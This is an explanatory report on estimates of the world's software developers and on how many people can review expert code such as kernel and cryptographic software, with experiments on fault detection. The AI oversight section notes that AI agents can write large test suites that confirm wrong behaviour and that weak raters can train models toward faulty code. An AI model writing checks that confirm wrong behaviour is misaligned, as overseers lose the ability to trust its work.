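# How many software developers there are, and how many can review expert code

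## What does it mean to review expert code?

Software developers write and maintain computer programs. Market research firms estimate that there are roughly 20 to 50 million of them, though each firm defines the occupation differently. On most shared programs, a developer must propose a change (called a patch, commit or pull request in some projects) for code review, in which another person reads it and judges whether it is correct, safe and fit for the project before it is added.

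For much software, any competent colleague can review the code. Expert code is code whose faults have serious consequences and can't be seen by a reader without specialised knowledge. Examples are the kernel of an operating system (the core program that shares out memory and hardware among all the others), cryptographic libraries, compilers, and programs in which many tasks work on the same data at once. A qualified reviewer is someone who can find most of the serious faults in a given kind of expert code. There are far fewer such reviewers than developers, and nobody has counted the reviewers directly.

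The number of people who can review expert code matters more now that AI writes much of the new code. In JetBrains Research's *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a survey of over 15,000 professional developers, respondents attributed about 47% of their previous month's code entirely to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. This figure is rough, because respondents estimated their shares in broad bands, and the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and hand-written code add up to 112%. Developers who mainly use C and C++, the languages of most kernels and much cryptographic code, rely on agents least and still write 38% of their code by hand.

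AI writes even more of the code at the big AI companies. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Human developers then review that code, The Decoder reported in *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's code base, and engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025.

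Reviewing code has not sped up along with writing it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, comparing adopters with firms that had not yet adopted them. Coding productivity rose, but after firms began using agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. One developer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) said that reviewing an AI-assisted implementation by hand typically takes three to four times as long as generating it.

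### The path of a change

Google's published account of its own process shows the usual order. The author uploads a change with a description, and automated checks add comments. The author then sends it to one or more reviewers, who read it and ask for corrections, and this may repeat several times before a reviewer marks it "looks good to me". Google requires three approvals. Another engineer must agree that the code is understandable and does what the author claims. An owner of that part of the code base must agree that it belongs there, and someone with a company qualification in the programming language must agree that it follows good style. One person often gives all three approvals.

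Linux, the operating system kernel that runs most servers and phones, is reviewed by email. A developer posts a change to a mailing list, where other developers comment on it and automated systems build and run it. If the maintainer of that part of the kernel accepts the change, it goes into the maintainer's own copy of the source, and then into a combined copy where conflicts with other people's work show up. Only Linus Torvalds, who started the project, can merge changes into the main version, and he seldom picks them one by one. He directly chose 112 of the more than 9,500 changes in one older release, according to *How the development process works* in the Linux kernel documentation. He trusted the maintainers for the rest, and they in turn trust the maintainers below them, so the few people closest to a change are the ones who really judge it.

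Each step misses different problems. Automatic tests run the program in set situations and compare the results with the expected ones. They are easy to repeat as often as needed, but they cover only the situations that somebody thought to write down. A reviewer can reason about situations that have never occurred and ask whether the change should exist, but has limited time and mostly sees the lines that changed. Maintainers look for something else. According to Google, an owner asks whether the code will be hard to maintain and whether the team has the expertise to look after it, and leaves the line-by-line reading to the other engineer.

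Review doesn't guarantee that code will work, and the projects acknowledge this. Google calls review "neither a panacea nor the only check". In the Linux kernel, a reviewer vouches for a change by adding a line called the Reviewed-by tag. Under a draft definition of the tag on the Linux kernel mailing list (2007), the reviewer declared the change sound but disclaimed any warranty that it would work. The rules still describe the tag as "a statement of opinion". Kozlowski (2026), in *Clarify that "reviewer" is a person*, argued that tools can neither hold an opinion nor take responsibility for one, and that wording entered the Linux kernel documentation tree on 25 May 2026.

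### A fault that looks like a repair

This invented example contains a mistake that a reviewer can miss. A driver, which is a small program that operates one piece of hardware, controls a temperature sensor. At start-up, the driver requests a block of memory from the kernel to hold a record of the sensor. It then passes the record to a central registry so that other programs can find the sensor. If the registry rejects the record, for instance because another sensor already has the same name, the driver reports an error and stops.

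A developer, or an AI agent, notices that the driver stops without giving back the block of memory. This is a memory leak, a common and well-understood fault. The proposed fix is one extra line in the error path, the code that runs only when something has gone wrong. The line frees the block before the driver reports the error.

That would be right in most programs, but here the registry puts every new record on a list before it checks the name. Once a second, a background task writes the latest temperature into each record on the list, then frees the records that the registry has refused, so there was never a leak. With the extra line, the driver frees the block at once, and the kernel hands it to some other part of the system, perhaps one that is checking a password. Up to a second later, the background task writes a temperature into it. Programmers call this a use-after-free. It may do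 nothing, crash something unrelated an hour later, or give an attacker a way in.

The compiler accepts the change because freeing a block is legal. The tests start a sensor, read it and shut it down, and they all pass because none registers two sensors under one name. Even a test that did so would usually pass, because the bug does harm only if something else reuses the block within that second. A competent reviewer sees a short, tidy change with a plausible explanation. The lines that make it wrong are in the registry's file, which the change does not touch. To object, the reviewer has to know that the registry holds on to records it has refused, or think to check whether it does.

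The Linux kernel has a rule of this kind. Its function for registering a device can fail and still leave the device's memory in use, so the Kernel Hackers Manual's *DEVICE_REGISTER(9)* (2017) forbids callers to free that memory directly, even after an error. They must give up their reference to it instead. The kernel counts the references to each block of memory and frees the block when the count reaches zero.

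Developers do make mistakes with reference counts. In *net: Fix error handling in netdev_register_kobject*, Ma (2025) proposed adding a few lines to release references that the networking code appeared to leak. The reviewer Eric Dumazet pointed out that another function already releases them, and wrote that the change seemed bogus. One automatic test system also reported a corrupted block of memory, and another reported a use-after-free. The tests caught the mistake because one of the added lines ran every time the kernel removed a network device. They would have been much less likely to catch it if Ma had changed only the error path.

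Automated tools can also find such faults. In May 2026 a developer reported on the Linux kernel mailing list that a tool that inspects code without running it had found an error path that broke the registration rule, and that a manual check had confirmed it. The same month an automated reviewer built on Claude examined a driver change by Golaszewski (2026), *platform/surface: gpe: use platform_device_register_full()*. It reported no faults in the main part, but reported that a shutdown function the change had not touched would now use freed memory. These individual cases do not show how many faults such tools miss.

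### Writing, approving and finding faults

Headcounts of developers tend to run together three abilities: writing code, approving ordinary code, and finding serious faults in expert code.

Payrolls and surveys mostly record who writes code, which is weak evidence of the other skills that review requires. Whoever added the extra line to the sensor driver knows how to write code. AI has made the evidence weaker still, since people with no training can now produce working programs. *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report for the Computing Research Association, observes that such users lack the adversarial mindset and the vocabulary to spot the vulnerabilities that AI introduces.

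Approving ordinary code takes skill, but the skill is common, and companies often want review for reasons other than catching faults. At Google, any engineer may give the basic approval. The company reports that it values review more for keeping code understandable to other people, now and in later years, than for checking correctness. It asks reviewers to defer to the author's approach and to accept a change that improves the code base even if it isn't perfect. This policy is sensible for a company, but it makes a list of everyone who has approved a change a poor guide to who would have rejected the sensor driver.

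Finding serious faults in expert code often means rejecting a change that looks right. This ability is hard to measure from review records, because an approval looks the same whether the reviewer checked everything and found no fault or missed one. AI-written code probably makes the work harder. Developers interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* described code that was locally coherent and correct in form but hard to validate in its context, which the paper calls "false correctness".

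Part of the ability is general skill that carries over from one project to the next. A good reviewer of kernel code checks error paths carefully, knows what a use-after-free is, and can work out whether two tasks could run in an order that causes a bug. But a reviewer also has to learn each new code base, and the kernel's registration rule shows how much a review can depend on that knowledge.

In *fix unregistering device in nvmem_register() error path*, Miłecki (2021) tried to remove a line that released a reference after a failed registration. Miłecki had read the registration function twice and still thought the line was wrong, but it was correct, and removing it would have caused a leak. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, quoted the documented rule. Miłecki conceded the point but called the behaviour unintuitive, because most kernel functions need no cleanup after they fail.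 That expectation is generally sound, but it led to the wrong answer here. When the discussion turned to a sister function with the same requirement, Kroah-Hartman searched briefly and found "almost everyone getting this wrong".

The matter came up again in April 2026 in two threads titled *fix reference leak on failed device registration*. In an exchange with Li (2026), Takashi Iwai counted over a hundred places that call the sister function and only about five that clean up properly. Kroah-Hartman wrote that "obviously we all got it wrong". The obvious repair was to make the function clean up after itself, but Hovold (2026) pointed out that dropping the reference would trigger kernel warnings, because most callers use permanent records with no release routine. Hovold considered that arguably worse than leaking a little memory. A reviewer who knew the rule but nothing about the callers could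 easily have approved the repair.

The number of qualified reviewers therefore depends on the code and on how long they have to learn it. Someone qualified to review network drivers may be of little use on a cryptographic library tomorrow but quite useful in a year. Far fewer people could review a given piece of code today than have the general skill and could learn the code base, so anyone making an estimate has to specify which group they are counting.

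### Why the number matters for AI oversight

AI companies use human judgements of code to train models, grade them and decide what to deploy. These judgements are useful only to the extent that the judges can recognise the code's strengths and flaws.

In one common form of training, people compare two answers to the same request, and the company adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. Suppose raters compare the sensor driver with and without the extra line, and each rater has a one in five chance of seeing the fault. Those who miss it prefer the version with the line because it looks more careful. The faulty version then wins four out of five comparisons, and training pushes the model towards writing it. Adding similar raters makes the problem worse, because the faulty version wins about 94% of the time in a majority vote of five independent raters.

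Code review combines opinions better than a vote does, because one well-founded objection can stop a change. If five independent readers each have a one-in-five chance of finding a fault, at least one of them will find it about 67% of the time. But readers are not independent when the fault depends on a rule specific to one code base. Readers who don't know the rule are all likely to miss the fault, so having fifty of them instead of five might not help.

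AI developers also train and grade models on code using automatic tests, which need no rater. Someone still has to judge whether the tests check the right thing, and Burns and colleagues warn that AI agents can write large test suites that confirm wrong behaviour.

Another weakness of grading is that a judgement recorded as human may not be one. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed reviews of research papers, including some written by AI models. One expert admitted that they had not gone through a paper's code and had asked Claude whether a reviewer's claim about it was correct. Another thought the AI reviewer seemed right but had not read all of the code and could not be certain. The researchers had chosen these experts for their knowledge of science, not necessarily of software.

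Code review matters more now that the code under review includes the code that produces AI models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a company handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. The people who approve that code work under the same conditions as other reviewers of AI output. Burns and colleagues report that reviewers of very large AI-generated changes grow tired, trust the AI too readily and miss subtler faults. They also report that such faults have already led to security breaches.

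## How many software developers are there, and why do the estimates disagree?

The lowest of the main current estimates is that about 21 million people make software for a living. The highest survey-based estimate is about 51 million, but it includes students, hobbyists and people who build apps without writing code. Nobody keeps a worldwide register of developers, so every total is an estimate based on surveys, job statistics or online accounts, and on a choice about who counts as a developer.

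The larger total, 48.4 million for the third quarter of 2025, comes from *Global Developer Population* by SlashData, a market research firm. SlashData has since published a figure that implies a higher total. In *There are 19.9M Cloud Native Developers in Q1 2026*, Bollmann-Dodd (2026) counted 19.9 million developers who build software specifically for cloud computing (computing capacity rented over the internet), and put them at roughly 39% of all developers. Dividing 19.9 million by 39% gives a total of 51 million, or about 50 to 52 million once rounding is taken into account.

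JetBrains, which sells programming tools, counts only developers who are paid for the work, and its *Data Playground* gives 20.8 million for 2025. Evans Data's *Global Developer Growth and AI Adoption*, an undated page from another market research firm, gives 27 million. The firm only outlines its method. According to Evans Data's *Worldwide Developer Population Report* (2025), analysts gather outside statistics and use a computer model to pick out the variables that best predict the number of developers in each country. The model is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it gets from the statistics to the total.

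Counts of accounts on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where developers store code and work on it together, are far larger. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reported over 180 million developers in October 2025, and Microsoft (2026) told investors in July 2026 that the site had 225 million users.

| Source | Number | Date | Who counts | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlashData | 48.4 million | Q3 2025 | Anyone involved in a software project | Survey, combined with account numbers and job statistics |
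| JetBrains | 20.8 million | 2025 | People in a list of coding and data occupations | National job statistics, projected forward |
| Evans Data | 27 million | Undated | Developers, with no definition given beside the total | Proprietary model and survey |
| Microsoft | 225 million | July 2026 | GitHub users | Account records |

### How SlashData counts

SlashData surveys more than 10,000 developers about twice a year. It looks for new respondents each time through dozens of channels, and weights the answers to correct for over-represented groups. In SlashData's *There are 47.2 million developers in the world* (2025), research director Kostas Korakitis explained that the firm combines the survey with the number of GitHub accounts, the number of accounts on Stack Overflow (a question-and-answer site for programmers), and job statistics from the United States and the European Union.

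As a simplified example of such a combination, suppose a website has 30 million accounts, and 60% of the developers in a survey say they have one. If each account belongs to a different developer, there are 50 million developers, because 30 million is 60% of 50 million.

This calculation can give a total that is too low or too high. Keen developers are probably more likely than others both to answer surveys and to have an account, so surveys probably overstate the share of developers who have one. If only 50% of all developers have an account, the true total is 60 million. But if 6 million of the accounts are duplicates or belong to people who don't develop software, only 24 million are left, and the true total is 40 million. SlashData can compare several sources, which gives it some protection against these errors. It doesn't use page views or downloads, because a developer who tests software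 on several machines and browsers would be counted many times.

The regional figures depend more heavily on the survey. SlashData avoids the doubtful assumption that other regions resemble the US or the EU by using its respondents' locations to estimate how many developers live in each region. A region's count can therefore rise just because the survey reaches more people there, unless the weighting corrects for this.

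SlashData defines a developer very broadly, as "anyone involved in software development projects in any capacity", in Korakitis's words. This includes people who use visual tools to assemble programs from ready-made parts on a screen. SlashData estimates that their number grew from 5 million in 2022 to nearly 9 million in 2025. Some of them also write code, but an office worker who only uses a visual tool to automate invoices could count as a developer too.

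SlashData's *The Global Developer Population 2017* (2017) placed developers on a continuous spectrum of involvement with code. It called the choice of cutoff for who counts as a developer arbitrary and a source of fundamental uncertainty in the estimate.

### How JetBrains counts

JetBrains starts from official job statistics. Countries define programming jobs differently, so it picks the occupations in each country that best match its idea of a developer. For the United States, JetBrains lists ten:

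- computer programmers
- developers of applications
- developers of systems software
- web developers
- database administrators
- database architects
- software quality assurance analysts and testers
- operations research analysts, who use mathematics to improve how organisations run
- statisticians
- data scientists

JetBrains then divides the number of people in these jobs by the country's population to get the density of developers. Official figures are often a few years old, so JetBrains extends the density along a straight line to the present and multiplies it by the latest United Nations population estimate. For example, if developers in a hypothetical country of 10 million people were 0.40% of the population in 2021 and 0.44% in 2023, the straight line would give 0.48% for 2025, or 48,000 developers. If the latest official figure is too old to support a trend, JetBrains keeps the density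 constant.

For countries that publish no usable figures, JetBrains takes the average densities of other countries in the region and uses the 10% quantile, the value that only a tenth of them fall below. In a region with data for eleven countries, this would be roughly the second-lowest density. This cautious choice is reasonable if countries without statistics tend to have fewer developers, but it undercounts their developers if those countries are typical of their regions.

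JetBrains tested the model on past data and found that the true values differed from its forecasts by 14% on average. An error of that size in the 2025 total would give a range of about 18 to 24 million. This range is rough, because errors in different countries may partly cancel out when JetBrains adds them up. The test also can't cover countries that have never published a true value, and it doesn't check whether JetBrains counts the right occupations.

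### How JetBrains' total rose by almost five million

A change to the method can move the total by much more than 14%. JetBrains' *Global Developer Population Reaches 19.6 Million in 2024* announced a new version of the company's model. The old version had estimated 13.4 million professional developers for 2023, so comparing the two headline figures would suggest that the profession grew by 46% in a year.

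JetBrains also recalculated earlier years with the new model, and its figure for 2023 is now 18.2 million. If the new model is right, the number of developers grew by about 1.4 million, or 8%, from 2023 to 2024. The other 4.8 million were people the old model had missed or left out.

JetBrains gave three reasons for the revision. It had newer data from international labour organisations and from its own survey. Its new model took better account of regional differences and of countries where the number of developers was growing faster. It had also added occupations, including testers and data scientists. Job statistics used to count these people in broader groups that included many specialists who don't code, but now list them separately.

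JetBrains didn't publish how much each change contributed, but US figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of adding testers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* counts about 188,000 tester jobs and 1.72 million software developer jobs in 2025. Adding the testers would raise the US developer count by 11%. The worldwide revision was 36%, so testers probably explain less than a third of it.

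### Why the counts of professionals differ

Students and hobbyists explain only part of the gap between SlashData's and JetBrains' estimates. Even without them, SlashData counted 36.5 million professional developers at the start of 2025, nearly 16 million more than JetBrains' figure for the same year.

SlashData's and JetBrains's estimates used to be close, which makes it less likely that they now differ because SlashData's definition is broader. SlashData's *Global Developer Population 2019 Community Edition* (2019) counted 13 million professionals, slightly fewer than JetBrains now gives for that year.

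| Year | Professionals, SlashData (millions) | Professionals, JetBrains, revised (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13 | 14.1 |
| 2022 | 21.8 | 17.3 |
| 2025 | 36.5 | 20.8 |

SlashData's count almost tripled in six years, while JetBrains' rose by about half. SlashData may have since revised its 2019 figure, which would make the comparison less exact. Still, there was no gap between the two counts in 2019, so a broad definition that stayed the same can't easily explain why the gap has grown so quickly.

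The gap may exist because more people have come to fit the definition of a developer. Visual tools have spread, and more people whose main job is something else now work on software projects. The sources behind SlashData's estimate may also have become less reliable, since the number of GitHub accounts has grown much faster than either firm's estimate of developers. JetBrains's estimate could also be too low, because a straight-line projection falls behind when growth speeds up, and assuming a constant density of developers misses any growth beyond that of the population. The published figures don't show how much each of these contributes to the gap.

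The firms disagree more about some regions than others. SlashData's regional figures include amateurs, so they need adjusting before they can be compared with JetBrains'. Worldwide, 77% of SlashData's developers are professionals. If the same share holds in every region, its 9.5 million developers in North America include about 7.3 million professionals. JetBrains estimates 2.9 million in the United States for 2024. Canada has about an eighth as many people, so with the same share of developers it would add perhaps 0.4 million, for a total of about 3.3 million. SlashData's adjusted figure is more than twice that.

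The gap in South Asia is similar. SlashData's 7.5 million developers there would include about 5.8 million professionals, while JetBrains counts 2.85 million in India for 2025. To make up the difference, India's neighbours would need about as many professional developers as India has, even though most of the region's people live in India.

The two firms' estimates are much closer for China. SlashData's 5.8 million developers in Greater China would include about 4.5 million professionals, compared with JetBrains' 3.9 million in China for 2024. But this agreement may be a coincidence. SlashData estimated only 2.4 million developers of all kinds in Greater China in 2022, fewer than the 3 million professionals JetBrains estimates for China in 2019. SlashData's estimate has risen much faster than JetBrains' and overtaken it, so the two could be far apart again in a few years.

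### What official job statistics show

The US figures offer the best outside check. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,717,800 software developer jobs and 187,600 tester jobs in 2025, about 1.9 million in total. JetBrains' figure of 2.9 million is about a million higher. The other occupations on JetBrains' list, such as web developers, database administrators and data scientists, would have to account for most of the difference, which is plausible because the bureau counts those jobs separately.

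SlashData's figure is much harder to reconcile with the official one. Even the adjusted 7.3 million professionals in North America are nearly four times the number of US developer and tester jobs. If the estimate is right, most of them must have other job titles. Official statistics classify people by their main occupation, so a physicist who writes simulations counts as a physicist, and a bank analyst who automates reports counts as an analyst. SlashData would count both as developers. Its number could therefore be a correct count of people who help make software, even though far fewer do so as their main occupation.

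The figure that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, usually publishes is a less direct check for Europe. It counts all ICT specialists, the people who work in information and communication technology. They include people who run networks or support users, so the total is a poor guide to how many develop software.

Occupation isn't a precise guide to who writes code either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says that software developers design programs and often work with separate programmers who write them. It says that writing code is not developers' primary responsibility, although some do it themselves. This description fits many software companies poorly, because the same people design and write the code there, but it shows that the official category is defined by the kind of job someone holds.

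JetBrains' total is the better starting point of the two for estimating how many people could review expert code, because it is closer to official counts and leaves out most people who are only slightly involved in software. But the US count can include a statistician who has never worked on a shared program, while it excludes a computer science professor who reviews a cryptographic library, because the list of occupations omits university teachers and researchers. JetBrains also excludes students and hobbyists, some of whom work on important open-source software (software whose code anyone may read and change).

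### What GitHub's number counts

GitHub had about 100 million users in early 2023, so its total has more than doubled in under four years. Growth has also sped up. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* reported about 36 million new developers in 2025, or 3 million a month. From October 2025 to July 2026, the total rose by about 45 million, or 5 million a month. That increase is more than twice JetBrains' count of professional developers.

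Many of the new users are beginners, according to GitHub, which based this conclusion on the popularity of practice projects that teach people how to propose their first change.

Others don't use GitHub to write software at all. *不写代码的人，正在涌入GitHub* ("People who don't write code are flocking to GitHub"), a 2026 article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), described a guide to living well that more than 27,000 users had marked as a favourite within a month. Another popular project is a collection of about 370,000 classical Chinese poems. The article also noted that one person may have several accounts, and quoted GitHub admitting that it couldn't fully explain the surge in activity.

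GitHub has 225 million accounts, which is more than four for every developer in SlashData's estimate and almost eleven for every professional in JetBrains'. Nobody outside GitHub can say how many of the extra accounts are duplicates, abandoned, or used by people who would not call themselves developers.

Counting only accounts that recently submitted code would once have removed many of these, but AI agents have made this filter much less useful. Agents now start 40% of the pull requests on GitHub, according to Constantin (2026) in *GitHub Universe*. By late October 2026, the site had also recorded 17.9 billion uploads of code that year, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. The number of accounts grew far less, so activity is no longer a good guide to how many people are involved.

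### Who uses the estimates, and why they don't measure skill

The main customers for these numbers are companies that want to sell things to developers. SlashData offers its estimate to firms that need to size their market and encourages them to use it in pitches and board presentations. Evans Data recommends its report to product managers and people in charge of corporate strategy. JetBrains invites visitors to its *Data Playground* to find the size of the market for their products.

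A broad definition makes sense for this purpose. A company that sells a visual tool or cloud storage wants to count everyone who might buy it, including people who couldn't spot a use-after-free bug in a driver. The companies that buy these estimates may also prefer a large market, but that isn't evidence that the research firms inflate their numbers. In 2017 SlashData included a section for readers who thought its total of just under 15 million seemed "awfully low".

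The surveys do ask developers what they work on. In JetBrains' breakdown for India, 1.9 million of the 2.85 million professional developers take part in code review, and about half a million work on system software, a broad category that includes operating systems. If the same two-thirds share took part in review worldwide, there would be about 14 million reviewers. But these figures rely on developers' descriptions of their own work, and the reviewer counts include everyone who approves ordinary code.

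Official job counts also don't separate experts from beginners. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says that people typically enter software development with a bachelor's degree and no previous experience in a related job. A new graduate and a kernel maintainer who both work as developers each add one to the total.

A very small group would be hard to measure even with a survey that tested skill. SlashData's estimate of cloud developers rose 28% in six months, from 15.6 million to 19.9 million, while its implied estimate of all developers rose about 5%. Over the same period, the share of cloud developers among people who build the server side of applications fell from 58% to 52%. Bollmann-Dodd suggested that the fall might be normal variation between surveys. If estimates for a group of many millions can change this much, estimates for a few thousand people would be far less reliable.

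The survey behind the 2026 figures had about 12,500 respondents, so each one stands for roughly 4,000 developers on average. If 4,000 people in the world could review a certain kind of kernel code, a random sample of 12,500 developers would include one of them on average, and more than a third of such samples would include none. A sample that happened to include two would give an estimate of 8,000, double the true number.

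## How much better are experts at finding faults in code?

Experiments can measure how well people review code, which surveys can't. Researchers plant known faults in a piece of code, ask people to review it, and calculate the share of the faults each person finds, called the detection rate.

The experiments show that developers miss many serious faults, even well-known ones. The experiments provide much less evidence about experts, because the participants were mostly ordinary developers reviewing short pieces of code they had never seen before. None of the experiments tested kernel maintainers on kernel code or cryptographers on cryptographic code, so any estimate of the experts' lead is an inference.

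### What ordinary developers find

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. The application had seven known vulnerabilities (faults that an attacker could exploit) of three common types. None of the developers found all seven, and the more experienced ones weren't necessarily more accurate or effective. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so part of the difference between developers may have been how readily they reported a problem rather than how well they understood the code.

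Detection rates depend heavily on the fault. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them software professionals, to review about 140 lines of code from a system for managing employees' holidays. The participants didn't know the experiment was about security. For 80 of them, the code contained a textbook fault called SQL injection: the program pasted outside input straight into a database command, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. For the other 66, the program accepted a quantity without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative number.

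Both faults occur because the program doesn't check its input, yet 65% of one group of reviewers found the SQL injection and only 21% of the other found the unchecked quantity. The two groups seem to have been equally careful, because similar shares of each (49% and 56%) found an ordinary bug that the researchers had also planted.

The researchers then warned everyone who had missed the vulnerability that the code contained one, without naming it, and let them look again. Of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it. Of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity, only 7 did.

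*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), a later experiment, tested how instructions affected 150 reviewers. The reviewers checked code that registered new users of a website and had two vulnerabilities. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password into a log file. It also scrambled passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. Some reviewers received no special instructions, while others learned at the start that the researchers were interested in security.

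| Fault | Found without a prompt | Found with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Unchecked quantity (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Password in the log (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| MD5 (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

The 2021 rows follow the same people before and after the warning, while the 2022 rows compare separate groups.

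The jump from 3% to 46% came from one instruction and no training. Many people who would normally miss the logged password can evidently recognise the problem, but they are looking for something else. One participant admitted concentrating on structure and readability. The number of people able to find a fault can therefore be much larger than the number who would catch it in an everyday review.

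Even when prompted, more than half of the reviewers missed the logged password. Some of the 2022 participants also received a security checklist, but it made no significant difference, even when the researchers had tailored it to the faults in the code. In the 2021 study, 45 of the 66 people who reviewed the code with the unchecked quantity never found that fault.

### Experience, effort and skill

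Years of professional experience didn't predict who found the vulnerability in the 2021 experiment. People who had reviewed code more often in the past year did better, as did those who said they thought about vulnerabilities while writing code. The statistical model included more than twenty overlapping characteristics and only 146 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of experience. Still, the result is a reason not to treat everyone with ten years in the job as a qualified reviewer.

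The 2022 experiment also gives some evidence that people who find one fault are more likely to find another. Of the 117 people told to look for security problems, with or without a checklist, 54 found the logged password and 73 found the use of MD5. The published totals imply that 42 or 43 found both. About 58% of those who found the use of MD5 also found the logged password, compared with about 26% of those who missed it.

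So some people did better in general, though it isn't clear how much of this was skill. Reviewers who spent longer on the task were more likely to find the logged password, so the better performers may just have tried harder. Their advantage was also limited, since about four in ten of those who found the MD5 fault missed the other one.

The closest thing to a test of experts took place while Braz and colleagues were preparing the 2022 experiment. Two security engineers, with five and two years of professional experience in security, reviewed a draft of the code, and both found both faults. Only about 36% of the ordinary developers found both when told to look for security problems, but two developers of that standard would still both succeed about 13% of the time by chance. The researchers were also using the engineers to check that the faults were realistic and possible to find, so they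 might have dropped any fault the engineers missed.

### Reviewing AI-written code

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, 2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers could judge AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that states something that should be true when the program reaches it, for example that an account balance isn't negative. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time, but incorrect ones only 49% of the time. They were about equally confident in both cases, and plain-language explanations didn't help overall.

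When the programmers had to call each assertion either correct or incorrect, they accepted 74% of the good ones and 51% of the bad ones. If half of a large batch were bad, about 59% of the assertions accepted in such a review would be good, compared with 50% without review. That is a very small improvement for the time the review takes. These results don't show that AI mistakes are harder to spot than human ones, because testing that would also require assertions written by people.

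*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested how reviewers react when told that AI wrote code. The researchers tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. Labels attributed some passages to an AI tool, although people had written all of the code. Participants looked at labelled passages for up to 60% longer, but their eye movements showed no closer reading. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't score who found them, so we don't know whether the extra time helped.

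*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with 447 Microsoft engineers. Each reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained between two and four planted bugs. Reviewers rated identical code as slightly better, more readable and more secure when it seemed to come from a principal engineer rather than a junior one. A note that the author had used AI had no detectable effect on the ratings.

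Comments were optional at first, and some of these engineers left none on code with planted bugs. The researchers then required at least one comment per review. Butler and colleagues give no detection rates, and a reviewer who left no comments may have noticed a bug without reporting it. But in a real project, an unreported bug goes into the program just like an unseen one. About 81% of the participants use AI at least occasionally when they review code at work, so unaided human review is becoming less typical.

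### How much does it help to know the code?

Most of these experiments deliberately removed one of a reviewer's main advantages, familiarity with the code. Braz and colleagues wrote new code for their 2021 experiment so that nobody would benefit from having seen it before. This is a sensible way to compare people's general skill, but it means the results probably understate how well people review code they work on every day. The results also can't show how often a skilled outsider would miss a fault like the one in the sensor driver.

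In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird analysed about 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects, using a program they had trained to identify useful comments. The share of useful comments rose steeply during a reviewer's first year at Microsoft and then levelled off. Reviewers who had already changed or reviewed a file also made more useful comments on it.

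This pattern could come from reviewers learning the company's code, but reviewers who make poor comments may also leave sooner, and managers may give newcomers different changes to review. A useful comment also doesn't always identify a serious fault, since it may only suggest a clearer name for a variable.

Relevant knowledge can also come from outside the code base. Only one of the 33 unprompted reviewers in the 2022 experiment found the password in the log. That person worked at a bank, which sends its staff warnings about sensitive information such as card numbers ending up in logs. A better programmer from another industry could easily have missed it. This is only one case, but many other participants, particularly those who missed MD5, also blamed a lack of specific knowledge.

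None of this evidence measures the effects of familiarity and talent on the same scale. That would take an experiment in which excellent developers new to a project and average developers who know it reviewed the same changes, including both faults that depend on the project's own rules and faults that any careful reader could find.

### Are some programmers ten times better than others?

Many people in the software industry believe that the best programmers are at least ten times as productive as others. If reviewing skill varied that much, a small elite might find most of the serious faults. The belief comes in large part from a 1960s experiment that didn't involve code review.

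*Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*, by Sackman, Erikson and Grant, tested whether programmers worked faster at a terminal connected to the computer than when they had to hand in a program and wait for the result. Twelve experienced professionals wrote programs and then debugged them, finding and fixing their own mistakes. Working at a terminal was faster, but the differences between people were more striking. On one debugging task, the slowest person took 170 hours and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1.

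Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, showed that this ratio came from comparing people who worked under different conditions. Within a single condition, the largest difference was 14 to 1. Excluding three participants who had used assembly language, which spells out a program in individual machine steps, instead of the recommended language reduced it to 9.5 to 1, which is still large. McConnell, in *What Does 10x Mean?*, defends a tenfold gap between programmers with the same experience as one of the most replicated results in the field.

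Much of the disagreement is about whom to compare. The ratio of the slowest person's time to the fastest's grows with the size of the group, because a bigger group is more likely to include someone extreme. Suppose working times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the typical person in the slower half takes twice as long as the typical person in the faster half. The slowest person will then take about 5 times as long as the fastest in a group of 12, about 13 times as long in a group of 100, and about 28 times as long in a group of 1,000. All three groups come from the same population, which has no separate class of exceptional people.

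Prechelt preferred to compare the slower half of people with the faster half for this reason. In Prechelt's data on 614 people from 61 experiments or parts of experiments, the typical person in the slower half usually took about twice as long as the typical person in the faster half. An earlier field study of 166 professionals at 35 organisations found a ratio of 1.9.

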